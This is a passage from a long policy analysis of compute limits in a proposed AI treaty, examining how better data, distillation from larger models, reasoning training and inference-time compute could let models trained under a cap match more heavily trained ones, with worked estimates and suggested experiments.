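The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI calls extrapolating the results to large runs heroic because it spans about five orders of magnitude. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is also well above the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues calculate a 3,360-fold saving. Developers training at the limit would keep all of that saving and lose only any further benefit from larger runs.

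Better data may explain as much of the fall in compute requirements as better algorithms do. Developers used to train models on barely filtered web pages, but now they select, rewrite and generate text to teach the skills they want. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports a small-scale test that compared model designs from GPT-2 to the recent OLMo-2, and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. On what it calls a naive reading, the result would mean that most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. Epoch AI also observes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

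Improvements in training data would be hard to restrict through a research ban. MIRI's draft would limit them to some extent, and inspectors could compare a declared dataset with approved ones. But people filter and organise text for many ordinary reasons, and much of that work needs no large training run, so a compute cap would do little to slow it.

Two other problems would remain even if the ban worked well. MIRI expected its treaty to take one to two years to come into effect, and at a factor of six a year, two years of progress would be equivalent to a 36-fold increase in compute. AI systems may also take over much of the research. MIRI accepts that restrictions would be harder to verify if many people had a model that could do AI research, and its draft allows existing models to stay in use.

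Research restrictions would probably make a fixed compute limit last longer, and the limit itself would probably help. The evidence doesn't support a particular number of extra years.

### Measurements that could settle it

The most useful experiment would measure how fast capability rises at constant compute and whether the gains grow with scale. A laboratory could train models at 10^20, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP (the treaty's limit) using the best public methods from each year since 2022, with no data from stronger models, and give them all the same unpublished tests. MIRI estimates that a run at 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so a government could easily afford the experiment.

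A second experiment would test the research ban. One team would look for better methods using only small runs, while another could use runs of any size. Each would then train a model with 10^24 FLOP. If the restricted team's model were nearly as good, a compute cap alone would barely slow the search for better methods. If it were much worse, Gundlach and colleagues' argument would be far stronger. Epoch AI also wants larger experiments on individual methods, a study of researchers who are short of compute, and better estimates for post-training.

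In the LessWrong discussion, the critic predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least training compute needed to score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index would be about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80 per cent range of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had needed 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier, so the central forecast implies a nearly 13-fold fall. Anyone checking the forecast would have to give new models the same tests as in 2025, and should add some that developers haven't seen.

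## Distillation from larger models

Some small models perform well partly because their developers distilled them from larger ones. This complicates any limit on individual training runs, because a distilled model trained with compute well under the limit can have abilities that first appeared in a model trained with far more than the limit allows.

### How distillation works

The developer runs the teacher on a large set of prompts, such as maths problems. The teacher's output can be a plain answer, a reasoning trace (the long working that leads to the answer) or the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. The developer usually throws out the bad answers, then trains the student to predict what remains, much as in pre-training.

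The teacher's word probabilities carry the most information, because they also show which other words were likely. But a developer generally needs the teacher's parameters or its owner's help to collect them in full, while any customer can get plain answers.

Epoch AI uses "distillation" only for training on a model's output probabilities and calls text written by a model synthetic data. DeepSeek also uses "distillation" for training on such text. This broader sense is more useful for a treaty because text is much easier to get than probabilities. Synthetic data is still a wider category, since a model can write practice questions, rewrite web pages or grade other text without being stronger than the model that trains on the results. The developers of Kimi K2, for example, had models generate practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

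Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters. According to Epoch AI, training it took only 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher.

Distillation can also happen by accident. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it didn't add them on purpose, but V3 may have learned from them.

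### The students of DeepSeek-R1

R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. The company used R1 to generate 800,000 training samples, then fine-tuned six existing open-weight models on them without using reinforcement learning. These models ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

To test whether the teacher was necessary, DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter base model behind one of the students with reinforcement learning instead of distillation, for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on the first try. AIME is a maths competition for American high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of easier maths problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

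| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32B student of R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Same 32B base, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 8B student of R1 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| 1.5B student of R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

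The distilled 32B model beat its undistilled counterpart on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME. Even the distilled 8B model roughly matched that counterpart on AIME and programming, with a quarter of the parameters. The distilled 1.5B model easily beat GPT-4o at maths, which DeepSeek calls remarkable, but did much worse at science and programming.

Other comparisons give distillation a smaller advantage, or none. The French company Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model both ways, and the distilled version averaged 60.7, while the other averaged 58.9. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares DeepSeek's 32B student with DAPO, a model that other researchers trained from the same base with reinforcement learning. On three maths tests, DAPO averaged 93.6 per cent and the student averaged 91.4.

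That lead is too small to mean much. The same comparison gives DeepSeek's student 90.2 per cent on MATH-500, while DeepSeek had reported 94.3, a larger gap than the one between the two models. The tests are also easy enough that neither model had much room to improve. But the result suggests that DeepSeek's twin was a weak comparison, and that good reinforcement learning can sometimes make up for the lack of a teacher. The more dependable advantage of distillation is its low cost to the student's developer.

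### Answers or reasoning traces

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a student on a teacher's reasoning and answers is a better use of compute than training it on the answers alone. Their teacher was Qwen3-235B, whose reasoning users can switch on or off. It answered the same prompts both ways, so the two sets of training data differed only in whether they included the reasoning. The researchers trained students of five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on 18 benchmarks.

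Student models trained on reasoning traces usually outscored those of the same size trained on plain answers. On open-ended maths problems, the 14B student scored 74.7 with traces and 53.6 without them. A 3B student trained with traces scored 55.4, slightly higher than the 14B student without them.

But the traces were 5 to 20 times longer than the plain answers, so training on them took more compute. When Boizard and colleagues compared students at equal compute, most of the advantage disappeared. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B student trained on plain answers matched a 3B student trained on traces while using a fifth of the training compute. Traces came close to being worth the extra compute only on open-ended questions, and only in students with at least 7 billion parameters.

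The study counts only the compute for fine-tuning and for running the students, so its result is less favorable to a compute limit than it seems. A treaty would also count pre-training, which uses far more compute. If the 3B and 14B base models had learned from the same amount of text, the 14B model would have taken nearly five times as much pre-training compute. A developer with a fixed total would then do better with the smaller model and the traces. Both groups of students also learned from the same strong teacher, so the study can't show how they would have done without one.

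### Counting the teacher's compute

Epoch AI lists three uses of compute behind a distilled model: training the student, generating the training data with the teacher, and training the teacher. A student can be under or over a limit of 10^24 FLOP depending on which of these the rules count.

Take DeepSeek's 8B student and suppose that its base model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, like the 8-billion-parameter model in the first section. Suppose also that the 800,000 samples averaged 5,000 tokens each and that the student went through them three times. The fine-tuning then took

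6 × (8 × 10^9) × (800,000 × 5,000 × 3) ≈ 6 × 10^20 FLOP

which is less than a thousandth of the pre-training.

Generating text takes only about 2 operations per parameter for each token, a third as many as training on it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) adds a usually smaller amount for keeping track of earlier text. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token. If DeepSeek kept only one answer in ten, R1 generated 40 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1's own training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

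Microsoft's phi-4, a second example, relied much more heavily on synthetic data. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives phi-4's size as 14 billion parameters and its training data as 9.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data with a version of GPT-4 took about a quarter as much compute as training did, and it considers phi-4 an extreme case.

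| Compute counted | 8B student of R1 | phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 7.2 × 10^23 | 8.2 × 10^23 |
| Plus generating the data | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.03 × 10^24 |
| Plus training the teacher | 4.7 × 10^24 | Higher still, but OpenAI hasn't published the figure |

The 8B student crosses 10^24 FLOP only if the teacher's training counts. Phi-4 crosses it if generating its training data counts, but by so little that the estimate could easily be wrong. Microsoft used 1,920 H100s for 21 days, and at 40 per cent of top speed those chips would have performed 1.4 × 10^24 operations. This hardware estimate matches the earlier one only if the chips ran at about 24 per cent of top speed. Inspectors could therefore disagree about whether phi-4 was legal.

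The European Commission's guidelines count the generation of private training data but not the teacher's training, which corresponds to the second row of the table. According to Epoch AI, President Biden's executive order left out synthetic data, which corresponds to the first row. Both examples are so far below the thresholds in those rules that the difference between the two counts hardly matters there, but it would matter under a treaty with a limit of 10^24.

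The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025, before later amendments, took another approach. It covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million, without adding in the teacher's compute. Because a rule like this depends on which model the student was distilled from, developers can't escape it by counting operations toward one model instead of another. But MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so a treaty that copied New York's $5 million threshold would miss every student trained within MIRI's limit.

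The third row looks like the most accurate count, but it is hard to turn into a rule. R1 had six official students, and adding all of R1's training compute to each student's total would count the same compute six times. Dividing it equally among the students seems fairer, but with fifteen or more students the 8B model would fall back under 10^24. Nobody knows how many students R1 has, because anyone can download it.

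If a teacher's full training compute counted toward each student's total, any student of R1 would be illegal, however small, because R1's compute alone is over the limit. That amounts to a ban on learning from large models, and a treaty could include that ban explicitly instead of relying on an accounting rule. Inspectors would still have trouble identifying unlabelled model output, such as the OpenAI answers in V3's training data.

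### Existing models as teachers

MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use, so they could all still serve as teachers. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Generating text doesn't do that, so the compute used to generate it would presumably not count towards the student's limit. A company could use far more than 10^24 FLOP to generate training data with an old model, then train a new student on the best of it.

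The draft treaty gives inspectors some control over larger student models, because they must approve any training run of more than 10^22 FLOP. Phi-4 would have needed this approval. The treaty's technical body could leave distillation off its list of approved techniques, or allow it only from weak teachers.

Fine-tuning an existing model, as DeepSeek did, could escape this control altogether. With the same assumptions about the samples as before, the largest of R1's students took

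6 × (70 × 10^9) × (800,000 × 5,000 × 3) ≈ 5 × 10^21 FLOP

to fine-tune. This is a twentieth of the draft's limit on post-training and half of the amount that a developer must declare. On MIRI's assumptions about speed, 16 H100s outside any monitored building could do it in under four days. Nor would restrictions on research help much, because developers already know how to distil a model.

The limit would do more to constrain student models trained from scratch. With 10^24 FLOP, a developer can train a dense model of at most about 11 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. In *Scale or Reason?*, students of roughly that size fell well short of their teacher, and the smallest students sometimes got worse. The 0.5B student scored 8.2 on general open-ended questions after training on maths traces, compared with 31.8 after training on plain answers. But developers don't have to start from scratch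 while larger open-weight models remain available for fine-tuning.

Closed models can also be distilled. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly accused competitors of collecting their models' outputs on a large scale to train rival models. Both companies have a commercial interest in making the accusation, but the method is clearly practical, since 800,000 answers is a modest number for a popular service. The owner of a closed model can hide its reasoning traces and probabilities and close suspicious accounts, but it can't hide the answers, because customers are paying for them.

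### Can students exceed their teachers?

Supporters of a ban can reply that a distilled model is seldom more capable than the model it was trained to imitate. If so, distillation spreads existing abilities to more people and cheaper models but doesn't create new ones, and a ban aimed at superintelligence can work without preventing distillation.

Most of the evidence fits this. All six of R1's students scored below R1 on every test that DeepSeek reported for them. In *Scale or Reason?*, the 14B student trained on traces scored below its teacher in every category. The gap was about 3 to 5 points on multiple-choice questions but more than 17 points on open-ended maths after general-purpose training.

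Phi-4 is an exception. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) say that earlier Phi models mostly distilled GPT-4's abilities, while phi-4 substantially surpasses its teacher at answering science, technology and maths questions. They credit the improvement to their data generation and post-training methods. This is the developer's own claim about a narrow range of questions, and phi-4 also learned from ordinary text, but it's enough to show that a student model isn't strictly limited to its teacher's level.

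A student can beat its teacher when the developer can tell good answers from bad ones. R1 solves 79.8 per cent of AIME problems on a single try, but given 64 tries it finds a correct solution to 90 per cent of them. A developer who knows the right answers can train the student on only the successful attempts, which are better than the teacher's average.

While building R1, DeepSeek combined the best outputs of an intermediate version with other data and fine-tuned the next version on the mixture. The score on AIME rose from 74.0 to 78.1. Scores on some other tests fell slightly, and the other data may explain part of the gain, so this is only weak evidence that training on filtered outputs alone improves a model.

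Filtering works best in maths and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to a long plan or a new scientific idea. It also can't select a solution the teacher never produces, although a student might combine what it has learned in new ways. Researchers could test this by training a student on filtered answers and then giving it problems the teacher had failed to solve in, say, 10,000 attempts. If the student solved many of them, that would seriously weaken the supporters' reply.

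DeepSeek also did not apply reinforcement learning to its students after distillation. It says that doing so could substantially improve them, but left that work to other researchers. A student that starts out weaker than its teacher may therefore not remain weaker. DeepSeek nevertheless thinks that going beyond human intelligence may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, which is roughly what a supporter of the ban would hope.

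### What this means for a ban

If the aim is to prevent new capabilities, ordinary distillation is a fairly small problem, because a weaker copy of R1 adds little risk when a treaty already allows R1 itself. The more serious risk is that developers use the strongest existing models to generate data, filter that data heavily and train the same models on it. Within MIRI's limit on post-training, a developer could train R1 on about 450 billion tokens of its own best answers. That is more than a hundred times as many tokens as in DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, if those averaged 5,000 tokens each. Nobody has shown that this would take a model far beyond its starting point, but a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence shouldn't be written on the assumption that it won't. The technical body could set a lower limit on post-training or, like the European Commission, count the compute used to generate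 the data.

A compute limit would do almost nothing to stop dangerous abilities from spreading through distillation. The fine-tuning runs are too small for inspectors to find, and a limit low enough to forbid them would also forbid a great deal of harmless work. Governments would have to control the teacher models, by restricting bulk access to closed models and preventing the release of new open weights. They can do little about weights that people have already downloaded. A ban could even help open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones, because the closed ones would improve more slowly.

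It is less clear how well a student learns the abilities that governments fear most. The studies described here tested maths, programming, science questions and general knowledge, where developers can collect huge numbers of examples and usually check the answers. Practical knowledge of how to make a biological weapon may be harder to pass on, since few people could check the teacher's advice and a small student has less room to store facts. Hacking skills would probably transfer more easily, because hacking is closer to programming and a computer can often test whether an attack worked.

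## Reasoning training and compute spent when a model runs

A developer can also improve a model after pre-training without a stronger teacher model. Reasoning training can raise a model's scores a great deal while adding little to its total training compute, and running the finished model for longer on a problem adds nothing to that total. A compute limit would be much weaker if either method could make a model trained within the limit as capable as one trained far above it.

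### What reasoning training buys

During reasoning training, the model writes many long attempts at each problem, and a program or another model scores them. The developer then adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely.

In a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and 50 per cent on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, while o1-high scored 77 and 95 per cent. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that the same compute spent on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. The scaling law in the first section is consistent with this, since with both exponents at 0.3, 10 per cent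 more compute removes only about 1.4 per cent of the loss above the floor.

Epoch AI warns that OpenAI hasn't confirmed which model o1 came from or how much compute it took, so the 10 per cent figure is a best guess. Unlike GPT-4o, o1-high also reasons at length before it answers, so some of the improvement comes from inference-time compute.

The evidence from DeepSeek is firmer. The company made R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to its V3 base model. According to Epoch AI, this training raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 10 to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps, using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Pre-training V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the reasoning training took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

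The EU's cumulative count would include that compute, but the total would rise only from 3 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, still well under the EU threshold. The count weights every operation equally, even though these operations improved the model's mathematical ability far more than the average operation did.

If every developer gained about the same amount from reasoning training, a regulator could account for it by lowering the threshold once. One reduction wouldn't be enough if some developers gained far more than others, or if the gains kept growing as developers spent more.

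### How much compute goes into it now

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI. By 2025, the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. Epoch AI concluded that reasoning training could soon make up most of training compute. That growth had to slow soon, though, because a developer that used a tenth as much compute for reasoning training as for pre-training would use equal amounts after one tenfold increase.

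xAI may have used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it made Grok 4 in 2025, according to a report cited in Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). That would be around 10^26 FLOP of post-training, yet Ord sees no great improvement in the model's performance and suspects that reinforcement learning is extremely inefficient at the frontier. He calls this evidence inconclusive. If he's right, the first gains from reasoning training take little compute but later ones quickly require much more, which would make a compute limit more effective.

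*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports a smaller share. It measured one developer's whole pipeline and found that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17 per cent of the total, excluding data the developer had generated in advance. The researchers expect the share to grow as models write longer chains of reasoning and learn to use tools. They also say that developers under-report the resources used in post-training.

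*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget. The best share for reinforcement learning was about 20 per cent in models with 50 million parameters and about 28 per cent in models with 680 million. Small departures from the best split made little difference, but the best share rose steadily with the budget. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, so this trend is not a reliable way to estimate the best share for them.

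With shares like these, counting reasoning training hardly changes which models exceed a threshold. If reasoning training uses 28 per cent of the total compute, the total is about 1.4 times the pre-training compute. An equal split doubles it, but the thresholds in law differ by a factor of ten. Reasoning training's effect on capability is the more serious problem for compute thresholds.

### A separate limit on post-training

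A separate limit on further training can cover additions that barely change a model's total training compute. MIRI's draft sets such a limit for existing models at 10^23 FLOP. R1-Zero's reasoning training used about six times that, so the draft would have forbidden it.

The protection might not last long. If the compute needed for R1-Zero's improvement fell sixfold a year, the middle estimate for training in general, the same improvement would fit under the limit after one year. Distillation can already achieve much of that improvement with less compute.

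The rule would also have to specify which operations count. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute for reinforcement learning into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the attempts. Developers can split the same total in very different ways. A larger model, for example, uses more compute per token, so the same budget covers fewer attempts or updates. Wilhelm wants researchers to publish the split along with the total.

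Generating the attempts is often the biggest item, as it was in the pipeline that *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* measured. If the limit doesn't count generation, this widens the loophole described for distillation. A developer could keep the best attempt in a hundred and train only on that. Generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it, so for each token kept the developer would spend

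100 ÷ 3 ≈ 33

times as much compute on generation as on training. A post-training run at the limit of 10^23 FLOP could draw on more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP of uncounted generation.

A developer that wants to comply can count all of this compute. *Thomson* (2026) reports the training compute of a new family of models by stage, using the European Commission's hardware method. In each stage of reinforcement learning, 32 extra B200 chips ran a judge model that scored the attempts, and the developer listed these chips separately. Checking such a record in a rival country would be much harder, especially if the attempts were generated in another building.

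### Improving a finished model

Inference-time compute can help a model by letting it reason for longer before it answers or make many attempts at the same problem. A scaffold can also give the model tools, save its notes and let it work through a long task in steps.

Repeated attempts are easy to analyse if something can check the answers. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

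1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 500 give over 99 per cent. A model that fails almost every attempt can therefore become nearly reliable with enough attempts, if failures do no harm and a checker can recognise a success. Such checks are often available in programming and hacking.

But p, the chance of solving a problem in one try, varies from problem to problem, and for some it is practically zero. That is why 64 tries raised R1's AIME score only from about 80 to 90 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance on every problem, R1 would have solved them all in 64 tries. More attempts with the same model may never solve the remaining tenth.

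McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how much extra inference compute improves current models' performance. Most of the team work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt at a task, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. The models could submit up to 999 answers. When a model's working text grew too long, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. In one condition the model was told whether each answer was right, and in the other it had to judge for itself.

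Scores kept rising well beyond the usual token allowance on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), TerminalBench (command-line work) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). They also rose in separate hacking tests with up to 100 million tokens. Scores on other benchmarks improved less. Feedback on whether an answer was right mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), where models could use it to guide their next attempt.

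McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods, so their results are closer to the minimum that extra inference compute can achieve than to the maximum. They also found that newer models generally got further with large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A regulator who tests every model with the same small budget may therefore miss more and more of what new models can do.

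Better software around a model can also improve its performance without more training. Epoch AI reports that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, does significantly better with tools than without them. It also cites Claude Code, an Anthropic product that makes Claude a far more capable coding assistant by connecting it to external tools and databases.

Each of these models would fall on the same side of a compute threshold with or without the additions. Epoch AI warns that the gap between a bare model and a well-designed system could widen as developers get better at building such systems.

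### The exchange between training and inference

Researchers have tried to estimate how much inference compute it takes to make up for less training. If T is training compute and I is inference compute per task, relative to ordinary use, a simple version is

effective training compute = T × I^k

The exponent k determines the increase in training compute that matches a given increase in inference compute. Ten times the inference compute is equivalent to ten times the training compute if k = 1, but to only about three times if k = 0.5.

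Estimates of k usually draw on a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI. Ord reads this as showing that ten times the inference compute can be worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, which puts k between 0.5 and 1. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) takes it to mean that doubling training compute and halving inference compute gives the same performance, so k = 1. An earlier version of Ord's argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), suggested 0.7 as a rule of thumb. The table shows how much extra inference compute would make up for less training compute.

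| Exchange rate, k | Inference needed to replace 100 times the training | Inference needed to replace 1,000 times the training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.7 | About 700 times | About 19,000 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 1,000 times |

The formula can't hold indefinitely. Ord says gains often level off after inference has grown by a few powers of ten, and that getting past such a plateau takes substantial research. Some of the larger numbers in the table may be out of reach. But developers have been extending the range over which more inference helps. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. The analysis of the exchange also predates all these reasoning models, so its rates are historical estimates, not measurements of current systems.

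Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass "may require only" 10^24 in a model that reasons longer or makes repeated attempts. At k = 0.7, this would take about 700 times the inference compute, which is plausible for some tasks. Ansari doesn't measure any pair of models to support these figures.

How well the exchange works also depends heavily on the task. Ord expects it to work best where an answer is easy to verify and where people need a long time to think. It probably works less well for recalling an obscure fact, since a model can't reason its way to most facts it never learned.

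### Ord and Heim on what a threshold still catches

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, separates inference used to serve people from inference used to make better training data, because the two have different consequences for regulation.

A model trained with less compute than the threshold can perform like one above it if it uses more inference when serving people directly. Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that matches one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference. At first, people might be able to afford this much inference only for a few important tasks.

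Expensive inference also has some safety advantages. If each task takes 100 times the compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model, so a new model changes the world less abruptly. Stealing a model becomes less attractive because the thief still has to pay to run it. However, someone who needs only a few dangerous answers can afford them, and more models would be good enough to provide them.

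In the February version, Ord said that a large shift to this kind of inference would "derail" governance by compute thresholds. By October, he had softened this to say that the shift complicates such governance. He argues that the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute, since a larger model can use extra inference too. He suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models trained to use heavy inference. He admits that this would make the rule more complicated and less clear.

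He also says that regulators should account for heavy inference when they test models. Ansari says the EU Act does not address inference. That is a fair description of its threshold, but Ord points out that the EU's code of practice requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account.

Developers can instead use inference to make training data, which produces a better model that needs no extra inference when people use it. Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which started as an untrained network. A search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced much stronger play than the network alone, and DeepMind trained the network to imitate that play. The improved network then guided a new search, and the cycle repeated.

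After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, the system had an estimated rating of 5,185, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. This training had brought the network alone, without any search, to a rating of 3,055, about professional standard. Search at inference added the other 2,130 points. By the usual rating formula, the network alone would beat the full system about once in 200,000 games.

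Language models might improve through a similar cycle, but Ord stresses that no laboratory has been seen to achieve this. Unlike most work, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. The EU counts this kind of inference as training compute, so it would push a model towards the EU's threshold. Under MIRI's draft, a developer could presumably do much of it without using up the limit, as with distillation.

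Lennart Heim, co-author of the 2024 case for compute thresholds, discussed inference at the end of that year in a ChinaTalk interview, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. He called inference a new paradigm that exists alongside the old one. He argued that pre-training still matters because larger models tend to reason better, and that a model that takes ten seconds instead of one to answer occupies its chips for ten times as long. Heim was defending American export controls on chips, not a cap on training, but his argument supports using training compute to screen for the leading models.

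Training compute is easier to defend as a screen than as the basis for a ban. A screen works if the models with the most training compute are still the most capable. A ban removes those models, so its success depends on how capable the remaining ones can become, including when their users spend more compute on inference.

### One hard task and a million easy ones

Heim's point about chips suggests that governments could also limit heavy inference by controlling chips, if it needs many of them. Ord is more doubtful. Inference doesn't need one huge data centre, so he expects it to make data-centre monitoring, checks on cloud customers and export controls less effective.

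The example of a new model with 10 billion parameters, which a developer could train within MIRI's limit, shows where each of them is right. Generating one token takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP. An ordinary answer here has 1,000 tokens, and a hard task gets 10,000 times as much inference, as in Ord's example. The last column assumes that 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored, run at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed.

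| Job | Tokens | Compute | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 1,000 | 2 × 10^13 FLOP | 0.003 seconds |
| One hard task | 10 million | 2 × 10^17 FLOP | 32 seconds |
| A million ordinary answers | 1 billion | 2 × 10^19 FLOP | 53 minutes |
| A million hard tasks | 10 trillion | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 1 year |

These times are optimistic, because chips often run well below that speed when they generate text. At a tenth of the speed, the hard task would still take only about five minutes. If the model had to write all ten million tokens in one chain, at 100 tokens a second, the task would take a little over a day but wouldn't require more chips.

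No limit on chips will stop a model from being used for one hard task. A company that answers a million ordinary questions a day could add a task that takes as much computation as 10,000 of them, and its daily total would rise by only 1 per cent. This matters most for misuse, where a single working attack or set of instructions may be enough to cause harm.

Chip limits would do much more against heavy inference on a large scale. Completing a million hard tasks a day would take nearly 6,000 H100s, and MIRI thinks governments could find a cluster of 10,000 fairly easily. A project to automate AI research might need that scale, because it would run many copies of a model for months. Heim similarly says that ten times the compute amounts to ten times as many AI workers.

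The hardwired pause described in the section on bans would leave this route open, because factories would switch to making chips that run models and the supply of inference would keep growing. Even if spending stayed level, it would buy almost 14 times as much inference after ten years if computation per dollar rose by a factor of 1.3 a year, the rate quoted earlier for chips. At k = 0.7, that is equivalent to about six times the training compute.

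A treaty could try to regulate inference. Heim observes that running models depends more on fast memory than training does, so governments could restrict memory as well as processors. Such limits would also affect ordinary users. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that inference already accounted for 60 per cent of Google's energy use for machine learning between 2019 and 2021.

Inspectors could also monitor inference, the running of trained models. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and finds that 15 rely on technology that large providers already use commercially. None of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, which is the case a treaty most needs to cover. Monitoring individual requests would intrude on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does.

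### Testing a limit against heavy inference

The studies so far don't show how much inference would defeat a given training limit. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of inference carefully, but on commercial models whose training compute isn't public. A government could find out by paying for a set of models trained by one method with 10^22, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Each would get the same proportion of reasoning training and the same scaffold, then attempt unpublished tasks with budgets from ten thousand to a hundred million tokens.

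If the 10^24 model levelled off below the 10^25 model's ordinary score, even with more inference compute, then inference would be a poor substitute for training, and MIRI's limit would be safer than its critics suggest. If it caught up and kept improving, the treaty would have to cover inference or set a much lower limit. The tasks should include some with answers that are hard to check, because testing only mathematics and programming would make inference seem a better substitute for training than it is.

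To test the limit on post-training, the researchers could give several copies of the 10^24 model different amounts of reasoning training, from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to generate and score attempts. Steep gains below 10^23 FLOP would mean that MIRI's limit is too high to prevent them. If most of the gains came above 10^23 FLOP, the limit would be useful until developers found a method that needed less compute.

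## How far compute and loss predict specific dangers

A treaty body could know exactly how much compute went into a model, and how well the model predicts text, without knowing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, is an average over a large amount of text, very little of which concerns anything dangerous. Suppose one token in 100,000 deals with hazardous biology, and a model that knows nothing about the subject has a loss 3 points higher on those tokens. Its average loss would be only 0.00003 higher, too small a difference to notice.

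Loss can predict a particular danger only indirectly, if models that predict text better overall also tend to gain the dangerous ability. That tendency is stronger for some dangers than for others.

### Smooth progress and sudden abilities

A model's success rate on a long task can rise suddenly even when the underlying skill improves steadily. If a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is p^n.

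| Reliability per step | Success at a 10-step task | Success at a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.7% | 97% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each row has about a third as many errors per step as the row above it. If every tenfold increase in compute cut errors by that much, a regulator who counted only completed 100-step tasks would see no successes from the smallest model and only occasional ones from the next. A model trained with a hundred times more compute than the second would succeed three times in four. Real models can correct their mistakes, so the formula underestimates their success rate, but the curve has the same general shape.

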